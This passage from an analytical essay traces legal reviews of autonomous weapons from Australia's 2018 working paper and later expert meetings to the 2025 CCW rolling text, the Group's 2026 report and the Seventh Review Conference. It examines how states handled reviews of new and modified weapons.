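In 2020, Sanders and Copeland made the legal part of this idea more specific by proposing that lawyers take part from the design stage and continue to assess an autonomous weapon after it enters service. The review would focus on the parts that enable autonomous operation and raise issues under humanitarian law. Lawyers would consider a vehicle's wheels or radio only if they affected that operation. If an existing gun became part of an autonomous system, lawyers could build on the gun's earlier review and examine the new functions.

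Copeland later divided the process into three stages. During design, lawyers inform developers of the state's legal obligations. Before the weapon is used in armed conflict, they determine whether it is lawful. Once it is in service, they monitor whether it remains so. The Group reached a similar position in 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, it agreed that states must ensure compliance throughout the life cycle of these weapons and that reviews should consider technical performance, intended use, and possible tasks and types of target.

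Life-long review is the most convincing answer to software changes because it does not treat the first approval as final. It is also expensive, since Defence would need lawyers, engineers and test data for as long as each weapon remained in service. Australia would also need access to the software of weapons it bought abroad, which a foreign manufacturer might resist giving unless the purchase contract required it.

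By March 2024 the Australian Defence Force had revised its internal guide to weapons reviews. One part explains the traditional steps to legal officers, and a new part sets out additional analysis, centred on the functional review, for emerging technology, including autonomous weapons. Copeland wrote that the Force would try out the new step over the following 12 to 24 months.

### The expert meetings

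Australia also began comparing methods with other countries. The Australian Defence Force held the first expert meeting on the legal review of autonomous weapons in Sydney on 28–30 March 2023, with participants from governments, universities, industry and organisations such as the ICRC. For the preparatory report, researchers examined states' written submissions to the Geneva talks from 2013 to 2023. Articles of War's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), by Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski, reports that states' positions on reviews had barely developed since the debate began.

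The preparatory work produced 18 points for discussion, which the meeting refined and expanded into 30 elements of possible good practice. Participants also identified six challenges. Several matched those in Dörmann's talk five years earlier, including the scope of a review, the modifications that require another one, and technical obstacles to assessing compliance. Participants also asked how much contextual information reviewers need, where a weapons review ends and legal advice on a particular operation begins, and whether some supposed problems of autonomy in fact affect all weapons.

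The second meeting took place in Sydney on 16–18 April 2024. Experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The University of Queensland published the report, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024). Its themes include shared definitions, the security of autonomous weapons, the role of industry, and the need for expertise from several disciplines. Participants also discussed the difference between a review as a process and a review as an outcome, which matters if lawyers keep assessing a weapon after approving it.

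The report describes an emerging community of "like-minded States", and the list of participants supports that description, since it does not include Russia, China, India or Israel. The meeting could improve methods among governments already interested in reviews, but it could not show that the Group's wider membership would accept them. Australia took the work back to the Group in Geneva in August 2024, in a working paper on the expert meetings.

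Australia convened a third meeting in Geneva on 10–11 March 2025, in collaboration with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), government experts spent the first day presenting their national practices, especially for weapons with autonomous or AI-enabled functions. This sharing remained voluntary. Participants also considered work by the ICRC, civil society and academics to support national reviews.

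## How other states responded

### Reactions in August 2018

The Group's official report for 2018 does not name any state as responding to the working paper. The report lists the paper and includes general thanks to the parties that submitted papers on their national policies. The chair's summary of the debate usually refers only to "delegations" or "some delegations", so readers could not recognise a comment on the Australian paper even if the summary included one.

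Acheson also did not mention the paper in *Effectuating our intention* (2018), which covers the debate of 30 August, or in *Mind the downward spiral* (2018), which covers the final night. Australia had chances to present it. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists two Australian speeches on 29 August, one on the nature of the weapons and the human role, and the other under policy options. A delegate may still have discussed the paper during the meeting.

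Delegations paid more attention to weapons reviews in general, and most of it was favourable. They wanted to reaffirm the duty to review weapons and to share best practice, including national policies on autonomous technology and new methods of testing. After Dörmann's talk on 27 August, they agreed that sharing national practices would be valuable, because Article 36 gives no guidance on how to conduct a review. The Australian paper shared Australia's practice, but the chair did not cite it as an example.

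Delegations were less certain about international standards. They asked whether existing reviews met the standards Dörmann had discussed, who could develop international ones, and how anyone would monitor them. Some supported harmonised procedures and agreed norms. One suggestion was a technical comparison of national reviews, which could reveal shortcomings and lead to a compendium of good practice.

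The chair also recorded a concern that verifying another state's reviews could amount to interference in its national affairs. This concern has some basis, since an outside inspector would need test results and details of a weapon's intended use, which an adversary would also want. But without verification, common standards would depend on good faith as much as the present system does. A compendium avoids the problem because a state can describe its procedure without revealing findings, but the compendium would therefore provide little evidence of how well the state applies that procedure.

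### The rival proposals

Some delegations reasonably held that applying existing law better would be enough. Humanitarian law covers every weapon, and states and individuals are already responsible for how they develop and use weapons. A treaty would also have to define autonomous weapons, and some delegations complained that there were no working samples.

A broad ban might also rule out weapons that spare civilians. One delegation described an underwater vessel, still in development, that would compare sonar readings with a register of ships. If it detected a civilian ship, it would hold back its torpedoes or divert them. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy told the Group that if autonomy could bring humanitarian benefits and comply with the law, using it would be more ethical than not using it.

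This case is convincing for systems with a narrow task, such as the vessel. It is less convincing on human control, which humanitarian law does not explicitly mention. It also relies on governments to apply the law before they field a weapon, and few are known to conduct reviews.

Argentina's paper of April 2018 proposed strengthening legal review mechanisms. This approach builds on a duty that most states have already accepted, and it could start without a new treaty or an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The proposed comparison and compendium fit this approach well, though the chair did not say who suggested them. Even with better procedures, each government would still decide how much human control is enough.

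France and Germany proposed a political declaration, a joint statement without legal force. It would affirm that people should make the final decisions on the use of force and keep control over autonomous weapons. A code of conduct and a mechanism for tracking new technology could follow. States could agree on a declaration faster than on a treaty, and it would set out a common position on human control, which Article 36 does not do. Some delegations doubted that a non-binding text would be enough and saw it as a step towards a treaty.

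Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted the Group to negotiate a binding treaty at once. Their draft mandate called for "meaningful human control over critical functions", where "critical functions" generally means selecting and attacking targets. Delegations that shared this goal argued that existing law applied but was insufficient. A treaty would hold its parties to one standard, whereas national reviews apply whatever law already binds each state. The proposal's main weakness was political, because a treaty would not bind the leading military powers, the states most likely to build these weapons, unless they joined.

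The Group noted that these options were not necessarily mutually exclusive. A treaty could include a duty to conduct reviews, and reviewers would then check new weapons against it. States disagreed over whether reviews under existing law could replace new rules.

### The end of the session

According to Acheson, the draft recommendations on 30 August might have listed a treaty, a political declaration and enhanced weapons reviews as options for the following year. The final recommendation included none of them. The Group worked past one o'clock on Saturday morning and agreed only to meet for another ten days in 2019.

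Acheson blamed Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States for blocking anything stronger than a mandate for discussion. The official report does not name the states that objected. According to Acheson, the five called action "premature" and wanted the Group to explore the possible benefits of autonomous weapons. Australia had asked the chair to say more about those benefits in the report, while several other governments wanted references to them deleted.

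The Group adopted ten possible guiding principles, and principle (d) concerns weapons reviews. It states that "determination must be made" whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method in some or all circumstances. The wording closely follows Article 36, including the four stages from study to adoption, but does not name the article.

The principle differs from Article 36 in two ways. It begins with "In accordance with States' obligations under international law", so a state outside Additional Protocol I can read it as adding nothing to its existing duties. It also does not specify who must make the determination, whereas Article 36 places the duty on the state. This wording probably made the text easier for the United States and Israel to accept. The principle therefore has more political than legal value. It records agreement on reviews between parties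 to the protocol and states that never joined it.

In 2019 the Group kept the principle and expanded the list to eleven. The 2018 report does not credit the Australian paper for the wording, which clearly comes from the 1977 protocol.

### The objection from campaign groups

Two campaign groups, Article 36 and Mines Action Canada, object that few states conduct reviews, that most results are unpublished, and that reviews cannot settle which weapons are acceptable. The first two objections concern practice and are not arguments against reviews themselves. In an April 2015 statement to the CCW, Article 36 (2015) strongly supported efforts to increase scrutiny of weapons, but also urged states to begin work on a prohibition. It added that transparency could be a robust response only to the extent that states provided it.

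Supporters of reviews can reply that a shortage of reviews is a reason to conduct more, and that sharing procedures helps governments that have none. This is a good answer to the concern about numbers. States can also be open about their methods while keeping details of their weapons secret, which partly answers the concern about secrecy.

A legal review does not settle whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. The reviewer asks whether a state could use a weapon under existing law. Whether a machine should ever choose a person as a target is also a moral and political question, and a defence ministry lawyer has no mandate to answer it for other countries. The Martens clause, whose interpretation is disputed, does not settle it either.

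### Australia's stance on a treaty

Australia continued to support talks within the CCW. In November 2018 it called the convention the appropriate forum and said it looked forward to an extension of the Group's mandate (Australian Permanent Mission, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, 2018). In 2023, at the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, Australia called weapons reviews "a critical guardrail", according to the United Nations meeting record. It offered its second expert workshop as a way to develop best practices for states to adopt.

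By 2025 the Group was working on possible rules. In May, the Permanent Mission of Australia (2025) delivered a joint statement for 21 states, including France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, that called the Group's progress promising. In a separate paper for the CCW parties, Australia (2025) said it remained convinced that the convention was equipped to address new weapons technologies.

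This position is more open to new rules than the one Australia took in 2017, when it called a sweeping ban premature. But the work it endorsed did not commit anyone to a treaty, because the Group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which could be binding or voluntary. Any treaty would also need consensus in the CCW. Other governments went further in September 2025, when 42 states declared themselves ready to start negotiations on the basis of the Group's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*.

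### Reviews in the draft text

The draft came from Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026. He revised it repeatedly as delegations commented, and diplomats called it the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version from 26 November 2024 and several later ones. The draft's sections were called boxes, and Box IV dealt with reviews, testing and training.

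The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained two provisions on reviews:

- States should conduct legal reviews in the study, development, acquisition or adoption of these weapons. The text encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.
- States should ensure a review of any modification with a significant impact on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

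The provision on modifications was more precise than Australia's own rule, which requires a review if a change is "material". Under the draft, an update to a drone's target recognition could require a review even if the drone's purpose stayed the same. The review of a modification covered only humanitarian law, while the review of a new weapon covered international law in general.

Both provisions used "should", and the introduction to Box IV described them as additional to states' legal obligations. This was odd for parties to Additional Protocol I, which already have a binding duty to review new weapons. In *Box IV*, Stop Killer Robots' statement to the Group on 4 March 2026, Lauren Barnard asked the Group to delete the phrase describing the provisions as additional, because the campaign wanted the text to become a binding treaty.

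The basic disagreement had changed little since 2018. In a March 2026 article carried by ThePrint, Reuters reported that Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. In den Bosch told Reuters that other states saw gaps in accountability, since humanitarian law binds states and individuals, not machines.

In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged the Group not to weaken the draft's definition of the weapons or reduce its scope. The definition that emerged depends on what a system can do. On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said the Group had considered and rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A state therefore could not exclude a weapon from the definition merely by describing it as a tool for another purpose. A weapons review, by contrast, starts from the state's description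 of the weapon's normal or expected use.

### The final report

The Group adopted its report by consensus that evening. A few hours earlier, Turkey had put on record its understanding that the provisions using "must", including paragraph 37 on legal reviews, reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only to the extent of its own duties. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that joining the consensus did not mean accepting these provisions as settled customary law.

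On Turkey's reading, the change from "should" in December to "must" in September creates no duty to conduct reviews for a state that does not already have one, although the new wording appears stronger. Principle (d) left the same ambiguity in 2018. Parties to the protocol must already conduct reviews, so stronger wording would have mattered most for the states outside it.

The provision on modified weapons was removed. Delegations discussed this the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Ireland said it was disappointed by the removal, as the chair's draft of 5 June had included a need for reviews after modification. France listed the subject among those that experts needed to discuss further. The United States said the Group had not had enough time to agree on when and how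 states should review modifications.

The removal is a step back from 2018, when the Group called in its report for reviews of modifications that significantly change how a weapon is used. The final report omits the kind of review that autonomous weapons need most, since their software can change after approval. States that already review modified weapons, including Australia, can continue to do so, but other states have less reason to start.

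The Group also dropped references to the reliability and predictability of these weapons. The ICRC regretted that a proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons was not retained despite broad support. Such a ban would have given reviewers a specific rule on predictability, which Article 36 lacks.

Several delegations still wanted to exchange national practice. The United States argued that voluntary exchanges would inform work on an instrument and build confidence. India wanted the Group to host discussions where states could explain how they were applying the agreed elements and share best practices. Such exchanges resemble what Australia did with its 2018 paper and later expert meetings, but no speaker in the debate mentioned the paper, and Australia did not speak.

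### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, a periodic meeting where they examine the convention and can decide on new protocols. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had also called for negotiations to begin by the end of the year.

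Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that the proposal had majority support early in the week, but that Russia and the United States weakened the text over several days. By Thursday the draft described a future agreement that would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This was close to the position of the states that had considered existing law sufficient in 2018.

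At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the text still provided for states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating an instrument and to including prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to look outside the CCW.

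The new talks could still restore the provision on modified weapons. France and the United States disagree about a treaty, but both named reviews of modified weapons as unfinished work. A state could also adopt the December 2025 wording in its own procedures without waiting for the outcome of the talks.
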